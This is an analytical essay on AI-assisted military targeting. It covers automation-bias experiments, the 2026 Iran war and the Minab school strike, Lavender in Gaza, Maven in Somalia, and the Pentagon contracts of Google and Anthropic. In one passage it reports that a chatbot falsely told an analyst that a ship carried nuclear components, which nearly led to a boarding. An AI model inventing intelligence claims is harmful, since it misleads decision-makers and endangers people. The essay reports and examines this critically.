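Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. When nearly everything a system scans is friendly, a tiny error rate per object can become a high error rate per shot. The same would apply to software that searches a city's traffic for a few missile trucks. The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because it engaged all nine threatening missiles and none of them caused damage. Crews who completely distrusted the system might have let some of those missiles through.

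### Experiments with aircraft identification

Inquiries into disasters cannot show how often people defer to a machine, because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by their shape. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer.

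After most of these answers, an adviser gave an opinion on whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with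 perfect scores.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake, so the 23 per cent is not a rate of automation bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively.

A follow-up study measured errors more directly and tested people who might make them in war. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture could settle the answer.

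| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, share of trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the paper's headline result, but it understates how often wrong advice misled people. Judging by the numbers of trials, it also counts cases in which the AI was right. The third row comes from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, so it is the better guide. By either measure, cadets made fewer than half as many of these errors as civilians.

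Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. This is plausible, but cadets were not assigned to West Point at random. They were also much better at the task, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, which makes these other explanations less likely but does not show that any particular course caused the gap.

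The study also gives some evidence on whether it helps to tell reviewers how reliable a system is. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The descriptions made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they were told, but a false assurance would have influenced them just as much. A confidence score beside a target could mislead reviewers in the same way if the system had been tested in conditions unlike those in the war.

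Neither experiment tested a language model. The adviser gave a one-word answer about a picture. A model that condenses forty intelligence reports produces an argument, and a reviewer has to open the reports to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users verify an output for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A fluent paragraph from Gemini on why the warehouse is a missile store could therefore make a reviewer less likely to check.

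### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one.

Their own experiment is less informative about this failure than its figures of 44 and 45 per cent suggest. They recorded a rejection whenever a participant received correct advice and did not switch. Roughly half of the advice was correct, so the cadets' 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine-tenths of all the correct advice they received. The count therefore probably includes many people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that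 their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The measure gives little basis for judging whether West Point's training reduces aversion.

Whether a reviewer improves on the software alone depends on how often they approve invalid targets and how often they reject valid ones. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, 90 of them valid, and a reviewer rejects six of the ten invalid targets but also nine valid ones. The reviewer makes 87 correct decisions, while approving every target would have produced 90. If the reviewer rejected only two valid targets, the total would rise to 94.

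In both cases, though, the number of bad targets approved falls from ten to four. An army could reasonably prefer the reviewer with 87 correct decisions to no reviewer, because staff can nominate a warehouse again next week but cannot undo a strike on a family. The choice is harder for a Patriot crew, because failing to fire at a real missile can also kill people.

The software can also make a person's judgement worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a common way to measure this. Researchers count the cases in which someone starts with the right answer and changes it because of wrong advice, which the paper calls "negative consultations". If these outnumber the cases in which advice corrects a mistake, people would do better without the software.

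Adding a second reviewer could reduce errors, provided the two work independently. If each catches 60 per cent of bad targets, the first misses four out of ten and the second misses an average of 1.6 of those four. But if both read the same misleading summary, the second may catch none of the four. The second reviewer will also reject some valid targets and add a delay, which may be too long if the target is moving.

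### From the laboratory to combat

Experiments with volunteers may exaggerate automation bias among officers. An officer who could kill civilians by mistake has a far stronger reason to check a machine's advice than a cadet who earns 0.1 per cent of a course's points for completing a survey. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs.

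Other features of the aircraft experiments could make real reviewers look safer than they are. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiments also could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine gave no alert, like the missile carrier under netting that never got a box.

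Their advisers were also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make reviewers less alert to its remaining mistakes. The total number of errors might still fall, but a low error rate in the software would not show that the human check was working.

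The effect of time pressure on people's reliance on machine advice is less certain than the debate about targeting suggests. The ICRC states that automation bias is particularly pronounced under stress. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people short of time relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others. Switching on AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points higher in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but these rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Liguori's warning about speed concerns workload, so it does not depend on whether time pressure makes people defer more to machines.

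Trained officers might do better than cadets because they have more experience, or worse because they work long shifts, answer to commanders who want results and may have used the same software for months without seeing it fail. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while the general who asked for Hawley's study of Patriot described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. They also point out that if an organisation instructs staff in its standing procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with any individual's bias.

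## What recent wars show about speed, error and human review

In Iran and Gaza, officers used software to help select targets on a large scale and under pressure. Reporters have since spoken to people who took part or who investigated what went wrong. How far either war supports Liguori's warning about speed depends on whether AI caused the pace, whether people had time to check, whether their check failed, and whether a slower process would have caught the error.

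### The opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Senior US officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. That figure doesn't show how many targets the AI found, because software can also support a strike just by showing the target on a map.

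The US military probably already knew about many of the first day's targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said Central Command keeps a list of Iranian sites, which the US armed forces have compiled over decades and military lawyers review. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. This fits Manson's remark that the first day's total did not have to be the result of AI.

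Maven did speed up turning that long-standing list into a set of targets for the day. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that work on target lists that once took hours took minutes (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Most likely, political leaders chose the pace and Maven made it easier to achieve. Nobody has shown how many targets Central Command could have prepared without it.

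By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. When planners use up their prepared targets, they have to rely more on new ones, which need the longest review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small". This was an informed opinion, and he gave no timings.

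### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

Physical evidence indicates that the United States, not Iran, hit the school. Video located by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next to the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, according to the legal site Just Security. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump told reporters the same month that he thought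 Iran had done it.

The school had once been part of the base, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and pupils had their own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the building as a military site in 2026.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike, so what outsiders know about decisions inside Central Command comes mainly from unnamed officials. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, in a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July. Later that month, members of Congress demanded the report's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand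 Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

### Old records, bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven

None of the competing accounts disputes that the intelligence was out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the strike's planners never saw the note. According to the New York Times, the record might have gone uncorrected for so long because the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a high priority.

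Three sources gave CNN a more damaging account, which The New Arab summarised in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". A CNN report carried by KEYT attributes the decision to senior commanders rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders knew some records might be wrong and accepted the risk.

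The officials cited by Bloomberg also blamed over-reliance on AI. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though why is unclear. The Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Any staff who took the absence of an alert as reassurance made an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not test.

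These last two accounts do not quite fit together. If the databases already warned that records were old, staff had less need for Maven to do so. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, in which case the systems would need a better connection. Or perhaps commanders saw the warnings and the staff who worked in Maven did not, in which case a rule would be needed to stop commanders from overriding a warning without a new check. Only the Pentagon's full report could settle which explanation is right.

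Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. This is a fair defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but the officials described people trusting Maven to do something it had not been built to do. A supplier can contribute to such a mistake through its training and its screens even if the program runs as specified, but no published evidence shows whether Palantir did.

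Albergotti argues that people were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. He says analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school that a machine could have compared far faster. His judgement that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" was premature, because he wrote in March, before the reports of bypassed warnings and misplaced trust in Maven, and his sources were former officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. His point about what software could have caught is stronger. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies.

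### Whether more time would have saved the school

Albergotti's sources told him that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. They were describing normal practice, and he could not establish whether anyone had asked for the further image analysis that normally follows when a reviewer spots an anomaly. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers could have looked at every target without having time to investigate further.

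The Pentagon's teams for reducing harm to civilians might also have helped, but their total staff had fallen by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten members to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Even the original ten, working around the clock, could have spent only about 14 minutes on each of the day's 1,000 targets, so they would have had to start earlier or concentrate on doubtful cases.

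More time with the same target folder probably would not have helped, because the analyst's 2019 note was not in it. Checking the target against other sources probably would have exposed the mistake. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and comparing recent and old satellite images would have shown the new walls and entrance. At half an hour per target, a large headquarters could have checked all thousand targets this way within a few days. If the databases already marked old records, staff could have started with those.

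If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab gives Liguori's warning considerable support, because people in a hurry skipped a check that would probably have worked. But the hurry came at least partly from commanders and the White House. The record had also been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time nobody was rushing to attack.

The law of war does not excuse an attacker for haste it created itself. In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed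 a failure to take all feasible precautions.

One known disaster among more than 1,000 targets is not enough to estimate the first day's error rate. Investigators and journalists looked closely at Minab because so many children died there. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would have attracted much less attention.

### What Claude did in Iran

Reports disagree about what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. The first two reports may differ only in wording, because officials could be using "point of interest" and "suggested target" for the same thing.

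Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. That is compatible with everything reported about the Minab strike, where people mistakenly approved the target. Amodei also said, four months after the strike, that he did not know what role, if any, his company's model Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web. This illustrates the monitoring problem that Liguori and Kirsch raised about Google.

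US investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, but no published account shows that Claude processed the record of the school. If Claude did summarise the target folder, it would have had the same outdated information as everyone else. None of these reports connects Gemini with the strike, which took place two months before Google signed its agreement for classified work.

A separate incident is better evidence of a language model introducing an error. Torpey reports that a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely described a Chinese-flagged ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and that US forces nearly boarded the ship. Because the chatbot made up the claim, checking the original intelligence would be the right safeguard. That check would not have worked at Minab, where the mistake was in the original database entry, a false record left over from years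 earlier.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed claims about hurried review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender to him as a machine-learning program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

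One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The sources said this check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. The army had approved this use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The people Lavender wrongly identified included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

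If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the list kept changing and the army did not attack everyone on it. It also excludes people who died because they were near a target. The officers said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

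The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. Part of the disagreement could be about wording, since a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants could fit both descriptions. But the accounts also conflict on whether the review was hasty, and the army has not released records that would settle the question.

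Later reporting gives Abraham's account some support. The same month, The Guardian described a recording of a 2023 talk in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how his unit had used machine learning to find new militants by starting with known ones. The colonel said that people still made the decisions. In December 2024 The New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel had weakened its safeguards for civilians, used flawed methods to find targets and rarely reviewed the harm after strikes. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but said that it still followed the law. Neither report confirms that 20 seconds was the norm across the army.

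Software was more clearly a cause of the pace in Gaza than in Iran. According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously targeted only senior commanders in this way, and officers investigated them one at a time. Its leaders then decided to target junior members as well. Lavender made it possible to compile tens of thousands of names quickly, which no staff could have done by the old method.

Even with 37,000 names, the army could have spent longer on each review. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. The war lasted many months, so the army had time for this, although it would have attacked some people later or lost track of them.

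By the officers' account, the check could not have caught most of the errors, because confirming that a target is male does not reveal that he is a policeman or merely shares a militant's name. A slower check probably would have caught some of these mistakes. The best evidence is the army's own trial, in which staff had to recognise wrong names by hand to calculate an error rate. More time would not have saved the families whose deaths commanders had accepted in advance. Those deaths fall under Liguori's broader objection to military AI.

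### Project Nimbus

No public evidence shows that Google's AI ran Lavender or chose targets in Gaza. But Google has closer ties to the Israeli military than the description of Nimbus as a general government cloud contract suggests. Biddle writes that the contract supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. In April 2024 TIME reported on a draft contract under which Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud and Google was to provide consulting.

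The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had requested more access for the Israeli military to the company's AI tools after the October 2023 attack. One document from November 2024 concerned access to Gemini for an assistant that would process documents and audio. Intelligence staff could use such an assistant to help prepare targets, but also for translation or administration. The request does not show whether the military ever used the assistant, or for which of these tasks.

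The closest documented link between a Google product and the identification of individuals in Gaza involves Google Photos, a free consumer service outside Nimbus. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had used it alongside a commercial facial-recognition program to pick out people in crowds and drone footage. Soldiers detained some Palestinians whom the program had wrongly identified. Google replied that Google Photos groups pictures by similar faces and does not supply the names of unknown people. The case concerned detention rather than air strikes, but it shows that a military can put a general-purpose tool to a use its maker never signed a contract for.

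The questions about speed, human review and error cannot be answered for Nimbus, because nobody has documented a strike in which Google's software helped select the target.

### Whether AI has reduced harm to civilians

Supporters of AI-assisted target selection say it makes attacks more accurate. The most direct attempt to test this with operational data concerns Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis in Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

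| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike for the rest.

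AI may have caused neither change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for attacking there. Previously, commanders needed near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that it is nearly impossible to isolate AI's effect in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The data count against the claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian deaths, but Maven could still have prevented some that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

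A raid in Syria shows how a successful detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

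If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified the men in it. Without that detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so AI contributed more directly than it did at Minab, where the target had been on file for years. No public record shows how long he had to decide or what else he could see, so it is impossible to tell whether a short delay would have saved the men.

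Accuracy figures do not much support the case for AI either. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. The figures are more than two years old, and newer models may do much better. They also measure software and people separately, but a headquarters uses them together, and analysts who correct the software's labels could outperform either alone.

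The closest thing to evidence of a benefit in actual operations is one unnamed person's account that Palantir's new features caught anomalies. The account does not include how many targets were involved or whether anyone called off a strike.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that he had often seen such harm come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that only copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster. Lewis thinks that AI tools could also help prevent them, but that armed forces rarely ask for features that do this and so do not get them. He worries more about whether anyone examines the results of strikes than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without that review a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

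## How the 2026 contracts widened military use of Google's AI

No public evidence ties Gemini to a particular strike, so the warning about scope depends on what Google's contracts allow. More than 600 employees objected to the terms before Google signed. Whether they had reason to expect narrower terms depends on what Google and DeepMind had promised since 2014.

### The promises of 2014 and 2018

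In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes". Nobody has published the sale agreement, so outsiders cannot check how long the condition lasted, who could enforce it or what counted as DeepMind's technology. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form the laboratory that built Gemini. Google could therefore argue that Gemini is not what the founders sold in 2014. Liguori joined a month after the merger, before Gemini's first release.

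Google made more detailed promises in 2018, the year it gave up Project Maven. Its first AI principles ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. DeepMind separately pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone else in doing so, and Hassabis signed the pledge himself.

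None of this banned military customers. When Pichai published the principles, he wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shares of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. An employee who followed the news in 2023 would have known that the Pentagon was a customer.

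The 2018 wording left room for dispute about target selection. Google could have sold Gemini to the Pentagon for translation without breaking the rule, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Setting it up to draft target nominations arguably would have broken the rule, because that "implementation" directly facilitates injury. Permission for every lawful use covers both translation and target nominations, and Google could hardly have granted it while the 2018 list stood. DeepMind's own, narrower pledge concerned autonomous weapons, so it never excluded AI-assisted target selection.

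### The February 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Under the new version, Google weighs a project's likely benefits against its foreseeable risks. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues that this cannot be true because Hassabis had announced the changes himself.

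Hassabis may have meant that Google had always judged projects case by case and still turned some down. It reportedly dropped a bid for a Pentagon drone contract after an ethics review. But employees could see from the old list what the company would refuse, and they can't know that in advance when it judges each project separately. Of the two accounts, only Turner's describes the text accurately.

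The revision weakens the complaint that the April 2026 agreement broke a standing promise, because Google had publicly dropped the 2018 exclusions from its principles more than 14 months earlier. Employees could still reasonably hope that Google would negotiate limits into each contract, as Anthropic had. According to Turner, senior managers told him throughout March 2026 that the leadership would not accept a deal for all lawful uses.

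### How access to Gemini grew

The five steps below, three of which came before 2026, expanded the Pentagon's access to Gemini. The War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, is the source for the details of the last step and for the user count of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform.

| Step | Users | Network | Permitted or stated purposes | What was new |
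|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: security clearance | Government customers with suitable systems | Secret and top secret | None specified | Gemini could run on systems that hold secrets |
| July 2025: agreement worth up to $200 million | The Pentagon's AI office and units working with it | Not public | Trial AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and administration | A Pentagon contract aimed at Google's most advanced models |
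| December 2025: GenAI.mil | Open to about 3 million staff and contractors; 1.3 million had used it by May 2026 | Unclassified | Everyday work such as research and drafting | Access for most of the workforce |
| April 2026: classified agreement | Staff on classified networks, number unknown | Classified | "Any lawful government purpose" | Permission for secret work, including weapons targeting |
| 1 May 2026: agreements with eight companies | The same staff, with a choice of suppliers | Secret and more highly classified | "Lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and administration | Official confirmation, and competing models beside Google's |

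The 2025 clearance did not commit the Pentagon to buying anything or settle which uses Google would allow. The July agreement was one of four; the others went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The $200 million was a ceiling for each company, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon spent on Gemini.

GenAI.mil gave many people access to Gemini, its first model, but many of them probably used it lightly. The Pentagon reported tens of millions of prompts in five months, and even 90 million would be only about 70 per user, or roughly one every two days. It also reported hundreds of thousands of agents. Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to the platform who complained in September, "I can't build agents". Perhaps the Pentagon counts simple saved assistants as agents, or some staff have features that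 others lack. The same official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems.

The clearest change in the April agreement was the extension of military use of Google's AI to classified networks. According to press reports, Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified military work by February 2026. Because commanders plan operations and select targets mostly on classified networks, extending the same permission there opened uses that the unclassified version could allow in theory but rarely support in practice.

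The May announcement named SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW, the German broadcaster, counted seven companies, leaving out Oracle, probably because Oracle (2026) had a separate announcement, also dated 1 May. The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. Having several suppliers makes each company easier to replace, which gives it less bargaining power if it later asks for stricter terms.

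### What "lawful" covers

No one has published the full April agreement, and reports quote its main phrase slightly differently. The Information gave it as "any lawful government purpose", while *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gave it as "any lawful purpose". In both versions, the law is the outer limit, and the agreement does not replace the list of excluded uses that Google dropped in 2025.

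Among other things, the law prohibits commanders from deliberately attacking civilians or launching a strike when they expect excessive civilian harm. But it permits AI-assisted target selection, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon regulates them through its own policy, which it can change.

The law can permit surveillance that employees would not accept. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. In practice, this could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Google's 2018 standard of "internationally accepted norms" might have excluded such work, but the agreement permits use for any lawful purpose. Its separate wording on domestic surveillance matters only if someone can enforce it.

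People can also disagree about whether a military operation is lawful, and United Nations investigators have challenged the legality of the Minab school strike. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use of Gemini is lawful, and a supplier that would disagree with them may not know that the question has come up.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The wording that Google accepted came from the Pentagon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, whose $200 million contract covered classified work, was the main obstacle. It had loosened its ordinary terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

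Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeal court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic agree by 27 February to all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Two days later the United States attacked Iran, with Claude still in use inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

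The Pentagon had used an authority it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during an operation. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

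The dispute was not about the kind of targeting that Liguori warned of, because Anthropic's two prohibitions allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in AI-assisted target selection, as it did in Iran. If Google had insisted on the same limits, officers could still have used Gemini to prepare target nominations, however little time they had to check them. The limits would have addressed part of the warning about scope but almost none of the warning about speed.

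### What the dispute changed for Google

Google signed about seven weeks after the order to remove Claude. By then its executives had seen that a supplier who refused the Pentagon's wording could lose more than one contract. Nolan points out that Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, and that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

Hegseth demanded the "any lawful use" language in January, before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, so Google would have faced the demand even without that dispute. The punishment of Anthropic made refusing riskier. It probably also made it harder for the companies to agree on a common position, since each could see that a rival was ready to take the work.

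OpenAI's experience suggests that Google still had some room to bargain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal after a backlash from staff and customers, and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

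This comparison is incomplete because OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, and Bullock noted that other passages might undermine the assurances he could read. If the published wording is representative, though, the Pentagon was willing to accept somewhat firmer limits than Google obtained, even after blacklisting Anthropic. Pressure from Hegseth would then explain why Google accepted the phrase "any lawful government purpose", but not why the accompanying limits were weaker than OpenAI's.

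### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. The courts have so far given opposite answers.

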